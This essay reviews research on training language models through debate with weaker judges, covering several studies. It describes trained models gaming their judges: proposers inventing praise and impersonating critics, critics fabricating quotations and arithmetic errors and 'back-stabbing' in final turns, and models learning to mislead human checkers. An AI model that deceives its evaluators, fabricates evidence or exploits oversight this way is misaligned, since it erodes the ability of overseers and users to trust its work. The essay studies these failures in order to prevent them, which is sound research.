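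Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found much the same on general user requests. They trained judges to imitate a stronger model, then used those judges to train other models. When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, their scores eventually kept rising while the stronger model's scores fell, and using larger judges only delayed this. When the judges reasoned first, the stronger model also came to rate the answers highly, but the researchers read the answers and found that the trained model had learned to deceive both it and the judge.

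People can be misled too, although the best-known evidence is weaker than it first looked. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about stories and another to write programs, rewarding both with automatic stand-ins for human approval. People then had three minutes to check each answer and ten to check each program. They approved of the models' work more often after the training than before, but the work was hardly more correct. The share of wrong story answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent with one reward and from 47 to 70 percent with another. For programs, the share rose by 18 percentage points.

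A later review of the code, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the training program had cut the stories so short that nearly nine in ten no longer had enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the stories. In terms of the earlier equations, true answers had almost no advantage over false ones, so the model could learn little except how to sound right.

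The reviewers fixed these problems, switched to a newer model and reran one of the three setups. This time accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but put the missing-text problems back, it learned very little but didn't hack the reward. They didn't repeat the study with people, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The figures from Wen and colleagues probably show what happens when the reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. That may be common on questions far beyond the judge's ability, but developers don't normally train models that way to answer questions about stories.

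### Four ways to train on the same problems

Kenton and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether an opponent keeps false answers from convincing a weak judge. They trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for secondary-school students. They used half the problems for training and half for testing.

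The judge could solve 67 percent of the test problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook it, so for most of each run a weaker model was judging a stronger one. The researchers compared four kinds of training:

| Training | What decides the reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | The judge reads Alice's solution | 72.6% |
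| Debate | The judge reads the solution and Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Debate with rebuttal | The judge also reads Alice's reply to Bob | No better than debate in preliminary runs |
| Ground truth | A program compares Alice's answer with the answer key | 77.3% |

The judge's eight votes set the reward as described earlier, and a rebuttal earned the same reward as the solution it defended. Each debater could reason before writing, and neither the judge nor the other debater saw that reasoning. Every run except the ground-truth run used the answer key only to measure the results.

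### Two points of accuracy and a steadier judge

The ground-truth run gives a rough idea of how much this model could learn from these problems if the reward were never wrong. Training with the judge alone fell 4.7 points short of it, and debate won back 2.1 of those points:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 0.45

This is the 45 percent of the "performance gap" that Kenton and colleagues report. The figure is uncertain because they had only one ground-truth run. If that run had peaked a point higher, the figure would have been 37 percent, and if it had peaked a point lower, 57 percent. The two-point gain is more reliable because it comes from four debate runs and three with the judge alone. The researchers put the probability that debate really has the higher peak at 99.9 percent, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

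Comparing peaks also makes the judge-alone runs look better than they should, because nobody can find the peak without an answer key. In those runs, Alice's accuracy rose and then fell, while her reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts became less accurate as she learned to write wrong answers that it would accept. A developer without an answer key would see only the rising reward and have every reason to keep training.

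With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40 percent of the way through training and then held, and the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before for much longer. A developer could stop training almost anywhere after that point and get a similar model. This matters more than the two points, because debate is meant for questions that have no answer key.

Slower training may explain some of this stability. Debate used the smaller learning rate mentioned earlier, and Alice got only half of each batch, so the debate runs may not have changed the model enough for it to go wrong. Debate's higher peak is evidence against this, since Alice learned more mathematics with an opponent than without one. But slower training might not delay learning mathematics and learning trickery equally, and a run with the judge and no opponent at the smaller learning rate would be a useful check.

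Debate also left about a quarter of Alice's answers wrong, and the judge accepted some of them. Kenton and colleagues don't know why accuracy stayed below the ground-truth level.

### Tricks that a real opponent removed

Without Bob in the debate, Alice learned to write his part herself. Her solutions began to include invented praise like that in the problem about the secretary's letters. About 90 percent of them contained such praise by the time training was 30 percent complete, and almost all did by the time it was 60 percent complete. She also wrote in a very authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem flawed.

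The judge behaved differently too, although its weights hadn't changed. Its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. It copied Alice's steps and accepted claims she hadn't justified.

When a real Bob took part, most of these habits did not develop. Alice still used shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but she no longer impersonated anyone, and the judge went through her solutions step by step. Kenton and colleagues cannot fully explain the difference. Perhaps an invented Bob who finds no mistakes is less useful when the real Bob speaks next.

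One of their debates shows how a critic can help a judge that couldn't have solved the problem. Three positive numbers satisfy

(*x*/*y* + *y*/*z* + *z*/*x*) + (*y*/*x* + *z*/*y* + *x*/*z*) = 8

and the task is to find the smallest possible product of the two sums in brackets. Alice showed that the first sum can't be less than about 3.62. She then assumed that it could equal 3.62, which gave a product of about 15.86. Bob objected that no positive numbers produce that value. He was right, and the true minimum is about 15.97. The judge tried several approaches and never found the minimum, but it did manage to check Bob's objection, and it ruled against Alice.

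Simpler changes to the judging didn't work as well. Kenton and colleagues tried showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better, but Alice learned to exploit this even faster than ordinary judging, because the judge's preference depended on things other than correctness. They also required Alice to write short, numbered steps. Accuracy then peaked lower and fell faster, perhaps because Alice put effort into formatting instead of mathematics.

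### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison with the weakened judge described earlier. This judge was unlikely to solve the problems itself, so it depended much more on the debaters. Alice quickly exploited it when she had no opponent. Adding Bob's critique slowed the decline in the judge's reliability, and adding Alice's rebuttal slowed it further. Accuracy on the test problems was also lowest with Alice alone, higher with Bob's critique, and highest with Alice's rebuttal as well.

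With the rebuttal, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge had been with a critique alone. It started out less reliable, but its reliability declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. This fits the equations for a whole run, in which a judge with a small but lasting preference for truth still trains an honest model, though more slowly.

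It is less clear that the rebuttal helped the judge reject wrong answers. A rebuttal lets Alice answer Bob's false criticisms when she is right, and this judge believed those easily, but it also gives her another chance to defend her mistake when she is wrong. The MCC, the overall measure of reliability, would improve whether the judge rejected more wrong answers or accepted more right ones. Alice's rebuttals used bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read.

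### Whether the opponent needs training

Training Bob takes up half of each batch and reinforces his false criticisms in the weights he shares with Alice. A developer could avoid both problems by using a fixed model as the critic, if that worked as well.

In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, fixed critics gave results similar to training with no critic, or worse, and the researchers concluded that Bob, the critic, has to learn alongside Alice. In best-of-N experiments by Arcadia Alignment, however, a critic that had only received instructions was about as useful as one that the researchers had optimised.

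Arcadia's researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker Qwen model read each exchange and was asked whether the solution was correct, and the score was how likely the model was to answer "yes". The researchers could strengthen either side by favouring its most successful texts. The critic's benefit on programming problems, described earlier, also appeared with formal proofs. But choosing the most damaging of ten critiques, rather than a typical one, made almost no difference to accuracy on these tasks or on grid puzzles.

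Training optimizes the proposer much harder than picking the best of twenty answers does. Selection can make any kind of answer at most twenty times more common, so if one solution in a thousand impersonated the judge, selection could raise that to at most one in fifty. In the training runs, nearly every solution ended up impersonating the judge. Selection also treats each question separately, so a trick that works on one question doesn't spread to the others. In training, the critic is fixed and keeps missing the same flaws, so thousands of updates can teach Alice to exploit them.

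Arcadia's critics also had an advantage because each solution's score was averaged over many critiques. According to a follow-up comment on Arcadia's post, most of the critic's benefit came from this averaging. In the training runs, each of Alice's solutions received only one critique. A fixed critic can miss an error, so one critique may be a much weaker safeguard than fifty from the same critic.

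Neither result is firm. Kenton and colleagues describe their fixed-critic runs only briefly, and Arcadia's main results cover 28 questions, too few to rule out a modest benefit from optimising the critic. Better critics helped on five of the ten programming questions, because they could work out a case where the program failed.

Even those critics weren't always reliable. One program used a guessed formula for the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point on a map. For three points in a row, starting from the middle, the formula gives 6, but the correct answer is 5. One critique also calculated 6 and found no conflict. A stronger critique gave 4 as the answer, and the judge rejected the program with complete confidence. The verdict was correct because the formula was wrong, but the critique that convinced the judge also contained an arithmetic error.

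A fixed critic probably works until the proposer learns what it misses. If so, developers need a critic that keeps learning, but it doesn't have to share the proposer's weights. Kenton and colleagues compared a learning critic that shared the proposer's weights with critics that didn't learn. They did not test a learning critic with separate weights, so their result supports training the critic, but doesn't show that one model should play both sides.

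### When a critic stops a wrong answer

A critic is useful only if it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge uses that knowledge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined both conditions without training any model. They paired strong debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and grid puzzles. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposed answer, so it never had to attack an answer it thought was right. For comparison, they also had the proposer argue for its answer without a critic.

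In three of the five pairings, adding the critic cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. The judge rejected correct answers about as often as before. In the other two pairings, the critic made no clear difference.

The critics in the three successful pairings were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two pairings, the critics had little or no advantage. The judges in the successful pairings usually worked through the problem themselves before reaching a correct verdict. One of the other judges, a small OpenAI model, did so in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one, because it started summarising the critic's argument instead of checking it.

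The experiment can't show which condition matters more, since it had only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two. It does give developers a test to run before training, but passing it doesn't guarantee much about the end of training, because Alice's answers and Bob's critiques will both change.

Rebuttals added almost nothing in these tests. In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them 94 to 99 percent of the time. In Arcadia's experiments, rebuttals raised accuracy on programming problems and grid puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. The benefit that Kenton and colleagues saw may depend on a critic that learned to bluff in training, since a critic that is free to agree gives the proposer much less to rebut.

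Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer in training is worse than rejecting a right one, because accepting it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. This holds if only the proposer is learning. In shared-weight debate, the reward the proposer loses goes to the critic, so rejecting a right answer teaches the same model that false criticism works.

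### Making the judge answer first

In Zhou's remedy, which needs no critic, the judge writes down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. On a sample of 128 problems, this cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted from 72 percent to about 1 percent. Without this step, the judge accepted 72 percent even though it had been told to recompute the answer and reject the proposed one if unsure.

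When the judge worked alone and had room to reason, it got 93 percent of these problems right, far more than the proposer, which had to answer almost without reasoning. Seeing a plausible answer made the judge more likely to agree with it. Something similar may have happened to Kenton and colleagues' judge when it copied Alice's steps.

Zhou also used a stricter version as the reward, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer and accepted that answer only if it exactly matched its own. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the proposer's accuracy in mathematics hardly changed.

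This remedy works much less well for a judge that can't solve the problem. When Zhou tried it on programming tasks, it helped the larger judges but made the smallest one worse, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments solved 67 percent of the test problems, while Alice solved 75 percent. Under an exact-match rule, this judge, answering each problem once, would have to reject correct answers on at least 8 percent of the problems. It would also reward Alice whenever she gave the same wrong answer, and she could learn to predict its mistakes. A critic can still help on problems the judge can't solve, as Bob did in the problem with the two sums, because the judge only has to check his objection.

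## False criticism that defeats correct answers

A critic can stop wrong answers from winning, but it can also defeat correct ones. In a proposer-critic debate, Bob, the critic, gets every vote that Alice, the proposer, doesn't, whether or not she is right. He is therefore rewarded for winning votes with imaginary mistakes as well as real ones.

### Why conceding doesn't pay

Suppose Alice says that the water level stays the same. Bob can attack her answer or concede that it is correct, and the judge then rejects it this often:

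| | After an attack | After a concession |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice is wrong | 80% | 30% |
| Alice is right | 20% | 2% |

If Bob thinks Alice is wrong with probability *p*, attacking earns him 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) on average, and conceding earns 0.3*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*). Attacking is better by 0.5*p* + 0.18(1 − *p*), which is positive for every *p*. Even if Bob is certain that Alice is right, he earns ten times as much by attacking as by conceding (0.2 versus 0.02).

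The percentages are invented, but the result holds as long as the judge rejects both right and wrong answers more often after an attack than after a concession. Almost any judge who listens to criticism and sometimes misjudges it will do this. Knowing more about floating ice may help Bob pick a better attack, but it never gives him a reason to concede.

### Agreeing first and attacking last

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) observed the effect of this incentive during training. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, to play both roles on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. In a second set of runs, the judge was the Qwen model that the debaters started from.

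They tried two debate formats, with Bob speaking last in both. In the two-turn format, Alice proposes a solution and Bob criticises it. In the four-turn format, Alice then replies and Bob responds again. For comparison, they also trained Alice with the judge alone and with an answer key. Each training step used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 questions, and the algorithm compared each debater's rewards only with that debater's other rewards.

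Alice's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate formats finished between the judge-alone run and the answer-key run, as the researchers had expected. With the Qwen judge, all four runs had similar accuracy, probably because that judge already distinguished right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

However, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 steps in the four-turn run, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge's verdicts worsened in the same way, but more slowly and to a lesser degree.

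The transcripts show that Bob learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, insisting that it was incomplete or fell short of a proof. In the four-turn debates, he also learned to agree at first that the solution appeared correct, then declare it incorrect in his final turn. Wells and colleagues call this a back-stab. Alice can't rebut the criticism because she has no turn left when Bob makes it. His early agreement doesn't lower his reward, which depends only on the verdict at the end.

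Some of the rejections may have come from unclear instructions. MATH problems ask for an answer, so a complaint that the solution isn't a complete proof should carry little weight. But Wells and colleagues weren't sure they had defined the judge's three possible verdicts well, and they suggest that a clearer specification might reduce the problem.

Alice could keep improving because, as shown earlier, even a judge who rejects most solutions pushes her towards the truth if it accepts correct ones more often. Suppose 90 percent of her solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 30 percent of the correct ones and 10 percent of the wrong ones. Correct solutions still have a clear advantage, but false criticism wins 63 percent of all debates. These figures are only an illustration, because Wells and colleagues don't report how often false criticism wins. Rising accuracy therefore doesn't show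 that rewarded falsehoods are rare.

The accuracy results are preliminary. They come from one random seed, and the researchers put more effort into improving the debate prompts than the judge-alone prompt. The debaters' prompts also included a note about seeking the truth, and nobody tested its effect. The evidence for false criticism is somewhat stronger, because the behaviour appeared with both judges and is easy to recognise in the transcripts.

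### Telling the critic to be honest

Kenton and colleagues told Bob not to do this in the honest-broker prompt described earlier. The prompt put his duty to the truth above winning and warned that misleading the judge would be a failure in his role, but the reward still overrode it.

The judge also had instructions to ignore persuasive language and to expect Bob to look for flaws in correct solutions. These may have helped, but false criticism still won votes.

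With the standard judge, many of Bob's attacks were fairly mild, and some failed. In one debate, Alice had to find every *x* for which log₂ *x*, 1 + log₄ *x* and log₈ 4*x* form a geometric sequence, where each term is the previous one times a fixed ratio. She set *y* = log₂ *x*, which turns the terms into *y*, 1 + *y*/2 and (2 + *y*)/3. The square of the middle term must equal the product of the other two, so *y* is 6 or −2, and *x* is 64 or 1/4. She also checked that the first term couldn't be zero.

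Bob said he had found the "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from his prompt. He claimed that Alice's separate check contradicted her general method, and that she hadn't shown that 64 and 1/4 were the only solutions. Both objections were wrong. The judge went through the algebra, saw that the check was harmless and accepted her answer.

True criticisms can be harder for the judge to handle. If Bob points out a step that Alice did skip, the judge can see that he is right but still has to decide whether her final answer is correct. It can no longer rely on her reasoning, so it may have to solve the problem itself. Kenton and colleagues note that this loses part of debate's intended benefit, since spotting one local mistake should be easier than working out the whole answer.

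With the weakened judge, Bob hardly engaged with the mathematics. He mostly used the invented quotations and false accusations of misreading described earlier, emphasized with bold type and capital letters. His valid criticisms almost always concerned places where Alice had copied something incorrectly. A judge without step-by-step reasoning may not be able to follow a deeper objection, so Bob may have had little to gain from finding one. This judge readily accepted his claims, even though it could have checked Alice's solution for the supposed quotations.

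Kenton and colleagues also tried telling Bob to mislead this judge by inventing errors in correct solutions and defending wrong ones. At first he did this badly, making vague complaints about the problem's wording and missing or accepting obvious mistakes. Later he often bluffed by fabricating arithmetic errors, and training never corrected this.

Alice was given the same kind of prompt but learned to ignore it and solve the problems, because correct solutions won more often. Bob's instruction to attack correct solutions matched his reward, so training gave him no incentive to ignore it.

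### Critics without a word limit

The main results of Kenton and colleagues come from debates that limited Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words. The prompt stated the limit, and the reward fell in proportion to any excess. Bob's private reasoning had no length limit.

In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem. The judge tended to favour longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues report in their announcement of the results that Alice's accuracy then collapsed.

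False criticism can eventually damage the proposer's answers too. Alice can learn from the judge's decisions while it still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. But if Bob wins almost every time, right and wrong solutions earn nearly the same reward. For example, if the judge accepts 2 percent of correct solutions and 1 percent of wrong ones, the gap is one percentage point, compared with 20 points when it accepted 30 and 10 percent. Alice's few wins may then depend more on luck or presentation than on mathematics. This probably explains the collapse, but Kenton and colleagues describe those runs too briefly to confirm it.

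Accuracy was similar under all three limits, although Bob became more aggressive at 150 words and occasionally dominated the game. Kenton and colleagues conclude that critics will probably exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

This may partly explain why the Qwen run with the Llama judge went so badly. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens in each piece of writing, or roughly 550 to 600 English words, which is nearly four times the longest limit in the other experiment. They applied the same cap to private reasoning, which would have made real mistakes harder to find.

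Their judge was also weaker, and their problems were easier. Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen had largely mastered this dataset before training began. A critic has few honest ways to win against a proposer that is nearly always right, as the earlier table showed. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

### Whether it matters that the critic lies

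Kenton and colleagues argue that Bob's honesty mostly doesn't matter. They compare him to a defence attorney, who has to argue the case as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. After training, developers keep only Alice's first answer and discard Bob's part and any rebuttals. If his attacks make that first answer more reliable, the method has worked, even if some of the attacks were lies.

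They see some benefit in making the game hard for Alice. Bob reads her solution before choosing his attack, so she has to write one that will survive whatever he chooses. This makes the test conservative, because she can win only with a very convincing solution. Wells and colleagues argue similarly, but more tentatively, that a dishonest critic and a less accurate judge may be acceptable if only the proposals matter.

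Comparing these critics to lawyers is generous, because a lawyer may argue for a guilty client but may not invent evidence, which includes inventing quotations. Kenton and colleagues admit that Bob fell short of their ideal. Bob pointed out specific mistakes but also made silly attempts to win through emphasis, such as demanding that the judge reject a solution because of a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

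A more serious problem is that the developers' Bob is the same model as Alice rather than a separate lawyer. Developers can discard everything Bob wrote in training, but the rewards for writing it will still have changed the weights he shares with Alice. If training made the model more willing to invent evidence, users will get their answers from that changed model.

Kenton and colleagues worry that a coding agent rewarded for tampering with its tests might learn more generally that the ends justify the means. They hope that debate will catch such behaviour before it is rewarded. But when Bob wins with a made-up quotation, debate itself rewards misconduct, and it is hard to see why that couldn't generalise too.

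The honest-broker prompt might even make this worse. A critic told that the truth comes first is disobeying when he earns rewards by bluffing, while one told to argue against Alice no matter what is at least following instructions. A model rewarded for disobeying could learn that it can ignore instructions to be honest. Nobody has tested whether this happens, but a developer shouldn't assume that the honest-broker prompt is safer.

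The best evidence for the lawyer argument is that Alice's answers didn't get visibly worse in the main runs. Kenton and colleagues found that her first solutions looked much the same with the weakened judge as with the standard one, even though Bob was now bluffing constantly. When they prompted both debaters to mislead, Bob kept fabricating errors, yet Alice's accuracy peaked at roughly the usual level. If learning to lie as Bob had quickly made the model lie as Alice, the effect should have appeared in these runs.

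The one possible sign of spillover is that Alice used the same capital letters and accusations as Bob in the rebuttals. But she could have learned this from her own rewards, since both roles were trying to persuade the same judge. Comparing these runs with runs in which Bob had separate weights would help show whether spillover was the cause.

These experiments measured final answers to mathematics problems and how well the judge assessed them. The larger gap is that they didn't test whether the trained model was honest outside the debate, for instance whether it admitted uncertainty or reported its own mistakes. Kenton and colleagues leave the connection with deception and persuasion to future work.

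People often ask models to check a proof or review code, which is much closer to Bob's task than to Alice's. The claim that only her first answer matters doesn't hold for models used this way, so it seems especially important to test whether training makes them invent errors. Before and after training, a developer could give the model correct solutions, ask neutrally whether they contain mistakes, and count the errors it reports. An increase would mean that the model had carried Bob's habits into its work for users, even if Alice's accuracy hadn't changed.

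### Changing the rules of the debate

Word limits are the only remedy shown to stabilise a full training run, but they restrict true and false criticism alike. Bob's correct objection in the problem with the two sums and his failed bluff about the geometric sequence were both under 100 words. With the weakened judge, short bluffs were enough to defeat correct answers.

A word limit that prevents false criticism from winning can also help false answers win. Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, particularly in a long program or a piece of research, and if Bob can't explain such an error within the limit, the judge may accept a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues would like to find rules that let critics say more without overwhelming the judge.

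Wells and colleagues suggest making the final statements simultaneous, so that Bob no longer has the last word and can't tailor his closing attack to Alice's closing defence. This wouldn't by itself prevent a back-stab. Bob could still agree in his first critique and save his attack for the final statement, and Alice, writing at the same time, wouldn't know what to answer. To prevent this, the judge would also have to disregard objections that first appear at the end.

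Another option is to let Alice speak last, as in the debates with a rebuttal described earlier. That helped the weakened judge, but it also gives Alice the last word when her answer is wrong.

Developers could also return to free-choice debate, in which neither debater earns a reward just for opposing the other. Wells and colleagues found this difficult because their debaters often produced essentially the same solution and then either agreed or argued about superficial details. That may be harmless when both solutions are correct, but a training run in which most debates lack substantive disagreement won't teach the model much.

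### Changing what the critic is paid for

Wells and colleagues also suggest a large penalty whenever Alice can show that a criticism is spurious. But in most debates, the judge whom Bob is trying to fool would have to decide whether she has shown it.

A simple version makes each attack a bet. Bob gets 0 for conceding, 1 for an attack that wins and −1 for an attack that loses. He then gains from attacking only if he wins more than half the time:

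- A quibble that wins one time in eight earns −0.75 on average, so conceding is better.
- A bluff that fools the judge 60 percent of the time earns +0.2, so Bob keeps using it.
- A true objection that the judge accepts only 40 percent of the time earns −0.2, so Bob stays silent about a real mistake.

This penalty would probably remove most of the quibbles that Kenton and colleagues saw. It would do little against bluffs like those that fooled the Llama judge, and it could suppress the subtle objections that a weak judge most needs. A smaller penalty would let through more true objections but also more bluffs. Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs with draws may be the closest existing test of a safe reward for conceding, and they did no better than training without a critic.

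Rewarding Bob when the judge reaches the true verdict would fix the incentive completely, since he would gain by supporting correct answers. But this requires knowing the correct answers, and when Kenton and colleagues tried it, Bob learned only slowly. A developer might use this reward on questions with known answers and hope that Bob also criticizes honestly on the rest.

Where an outside check exists, it can also keep training from rewarding false criticism. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write short biographies and another to pick out a single claim that was likely to be wrong. An automatic fact-checker then compared the claim with Wikipedia. The critic earned a reward only if the fact-checker found the claim false; otherwise the writer earned one. If a biography contained no errors, the critic could earn a reward only when the fact-checker was wrong.

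The share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies by an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 65 to 89 percent. A method that checked every fact reached 87 percent but needed nearly six times as many checks. Wu and colleagues also report that critics that kept learning worked better than fixed ones, which agrees with Kenton and colleagues' result. In this setup, the critic could learn without being rewarded for misleading anyone.

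Debate is meant for questions that have no such fact-checker, but parts of a criticism are often easy to check. A program could search Alice's solution for every passage that Bob claims to quote and cancel his reward if one is missing. It could also test his arithmetic. These checks would have caught many of the fabrications that fooled the weakened judge, although Bob might switch to claims that the program can't test. Nobody appears to have tried such checks in debate training.

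### Leaving the critic out of the weights

A critic that isn't trained can't learn to win with false criticism. Elasky and colleagues used untrained critics that could agree with the proposer, and in the three successful pairings, a combined measure of how well the judge recognised right and wrong answers rose by 7 to 16 percentage points. But as the previous section described, Kenton and colleagues found that training with a fixed critic worked no better than training without one, and Arcadia Alignment's more encouraging results came from selecting among finished answers.

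Even without training, a critic can lose credibility by raising false alarms. Arcadia Alignment turned off private reasoning to save money, so its critics often announced several flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one. By then, the judge had good reason to doubt them. Private reasoning lets a critic discard mistaken objections before the judge sees them, but it also lets a trained critic plan a bluff.

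Developers could instead train Bob as a separate model and delete him afterwards, which would keep his practice at lying out of the weights that people use. But each winning false criticism would still deny Alice the reward for a correct answer.

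## Whether persuasion improves even when lying loses

Even if a developer finds rules under which Bob's lies about the ice cube almost never win, training may make the model better at lying. Bob loses because Alice rebuts him, and she improves along with him. When a person later asks the model about melting ice, there is usually no one to rebut its answer.

### Skills that need the truth and skills that don't

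*Truth-dependent skills* are persuasive skills that work only for a debater who is right. For example, if Alice is right that the water level stays the same, she can give a calculation that holds up however closely the judge checks it, and she can point to a real error in Bob's argument that it falls.

*All-purpose skills* help a debater argue any position. Examples include speaking in a confident tone and framing the question so that the burden of proof seems to fall on the other side.

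Many techniques belong partly to both groups. For example, a liar can quote a source selectively, but quotation usually helps the honest side more. All-purpose skills aren't necessarily bad. Clear explanation is useful, although it also makes a false account easier to believe.

In shared-weight debate, skills that help either side earn rewards in both roles. When the experimenter assigns the sides, a confident tone helps Alice win more often and Bob lose less often. As shown earlier, the training signal is equally strong on both sides at any win rate, so a habit that helps both gets about twice the reinforcement of one that gives the same help to Alice alone. Once both debaters sound confident, the effects cancel. Training still rewards the habit because it compares Bob's texts with each other, and his more confident ones do better against Alice.

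Training can still make debaters more persuasive when they choose their own answers. Near an honest equilibrium, Alice and Bob nearly always give the same true answer, so the judge has to choose between them by the quality of their explanations or by tone. Each debater wins half the time, and the training signal is strongest at that win rate. A model that has stopped lying can therefore keep learning what the judge likes to read for the rest of the run. That is harmless if the judge likes careful explanations, but if the judge prefers confidence, training will make the model more confident.

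Separate weights for the two debaters would solve only part of the problem, because a confident tone also pays for Alice.

### How a better liar can lose more often

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measured persuasion with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. They gave each debater one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. If *H* is the honest side's rating and *L* is the liar's, the honest side wins with probability:

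1 / (1 + 10^((*L* − *H*)/400))

How often each side wins depends only on the difference between their ratings. Suppose the model is rated 100 before training when it defends the truth and 0 when it lies, and training raises these ratings to 300 and 100. The table shows how often the false side wins in each pairing of old and new models.

| Model defending the false answer | Against the old model | Against the new model |
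| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 36% | 15% |
| New model | 50% | 24% |

Training made the model's lies more persuasive, even though they win less often when the model debates itself. In those debates, lies won 36 percent of the time before training and 24 percent after. But against the honest side from before training, the trained liar wins 50 percent of the time, up from 36. It loses more often against the trained honest side only because that side improved faster. A developer who saw only the results of the model debating itself would wrongly conclude that training had weakened the liar.

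If training had raised both ratings by 100, the false side would still win 36 percent of self-play debates. Any gain in skill that helps both sides equally leaves self-play win rates unchanged. So a rise in judge accuracy means the honest side has gained more than the false side, but it can't show whether the false side has gained.

### Testing the model against its older self

To find out, a developer has to hold the opponent and the judge fixed:

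1. Save a copy of the model before debate training.
2. Collect questions that were not part of the training, each with a right answer and a tempting wrong one.
3. Have the trained model defend the wrong answers against the saved copy, and count how often the judge believes it.
4. Compare this with how often the saved copy wins when it defends the same wrong answers against itself.
5. Swap the sides, to see how much the trained model has improved at defending the truth.

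If only the true side's rating rises, the model has learned skills that help only when it argues for the truth. If both ratings rise by similar amounts, most of the gain comes from skills that help either side. The false side's rating could also rise because the model has learned tricks that help only the false side, such as steering the judge away from a damning passage. The test can't distinguish these tricks from skills that help both sides, but either would be a reason for concern.

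Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, which they attributed to earlier training for honesty. Suppose the saved copy concedes in 20 percent of debates and wins 30 percent of the rest, for a total of 24 percent. If training merely stops the concessions, the total rises to 30 percent without any lie becoming more convincing. The developer should therefore count concessions separately. The developer should also control for length, because the model judge in these experiments gave higher ratings to debaters who wrote 200 or 300 words instead of 100.

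The choice of judge also matters. If a gain appears only with the judge used in training, the debater has probably learned tricks that work on that judge. Ideally, people would also judge some of the debates, since ratings from model judges may not hold for human judges. Khan and colleagues tested two of their weaker debaters on people and got very similar results from both, although model judges had rated the two about 140 points apart.

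A proposer-critic version would be even simpler. The developer could keep a fixed set of correct solutions, have critics from different stages of training attack them, and count how many the judge rejects. Kenton and colleagues came fairly close to this when they tested Bob against copies of Alice from nearby points in training. But their win rates combined his attacks on correct and incorrect solutions, so they don't show how much of his improvement was in false criticism.

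### Four experiments with assigned sides

Four earlier studies assigned debaters right and wrong answers to defend and measured the debaters' strength. All four used questions about stories that the judge couldn't read, and one also used several other kinds of task.

Radhakrishnan's 2023 experiments at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 2 with reinforcement learning on 1,586 questions and tested it on another 500. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's. Later versions of the model beat earlier ones, so training made it more persuasive. Radhakrishnan plotted separate ratings for the honest and dishonest sides but gave no figures for them in the text. More persuasive debaters had no strong effect on the judge's accuracy. In a further set of runs, accuracy rose from 73 to 78 percent, but those figures compare successive versions of a judge that was also learning from the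 correct answers.

More worryingly, Radhakrishnan also found that the judge's accuracy depended heavily on the difference in strength between the debaters. A debater much stronger than its opponent could therefore make up for the disadvantage of arguing a false position.

Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters of different strengths from four language models without using reinforcement learning. They did this mostly by generating up to 32 versions of an argument and picking the one that a model playing the judge found most convincing. Every debater did better when arguing for the correct answer. This advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters, and the judge's accuracy rose with it. With strong debaters, model judges reached 76 percent accuracy and human judges reached 88 percent, compared with 48 and 60 percent without debate.

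This is the best evidence that persuasion can favour the truth. But models can become relatively better at arguing for the truth while also getting better at lying, and another part of the study suggests that they did. Khan and colleagues applied the same kind of selection to *consultants*, which argue for an assigned answer with no opponent. Consultants assigned wrong answers improved more than those assigned right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive. The researchers suspect that the models already argued well for correct answers, so selection had more room to improve the deceptive arguments.

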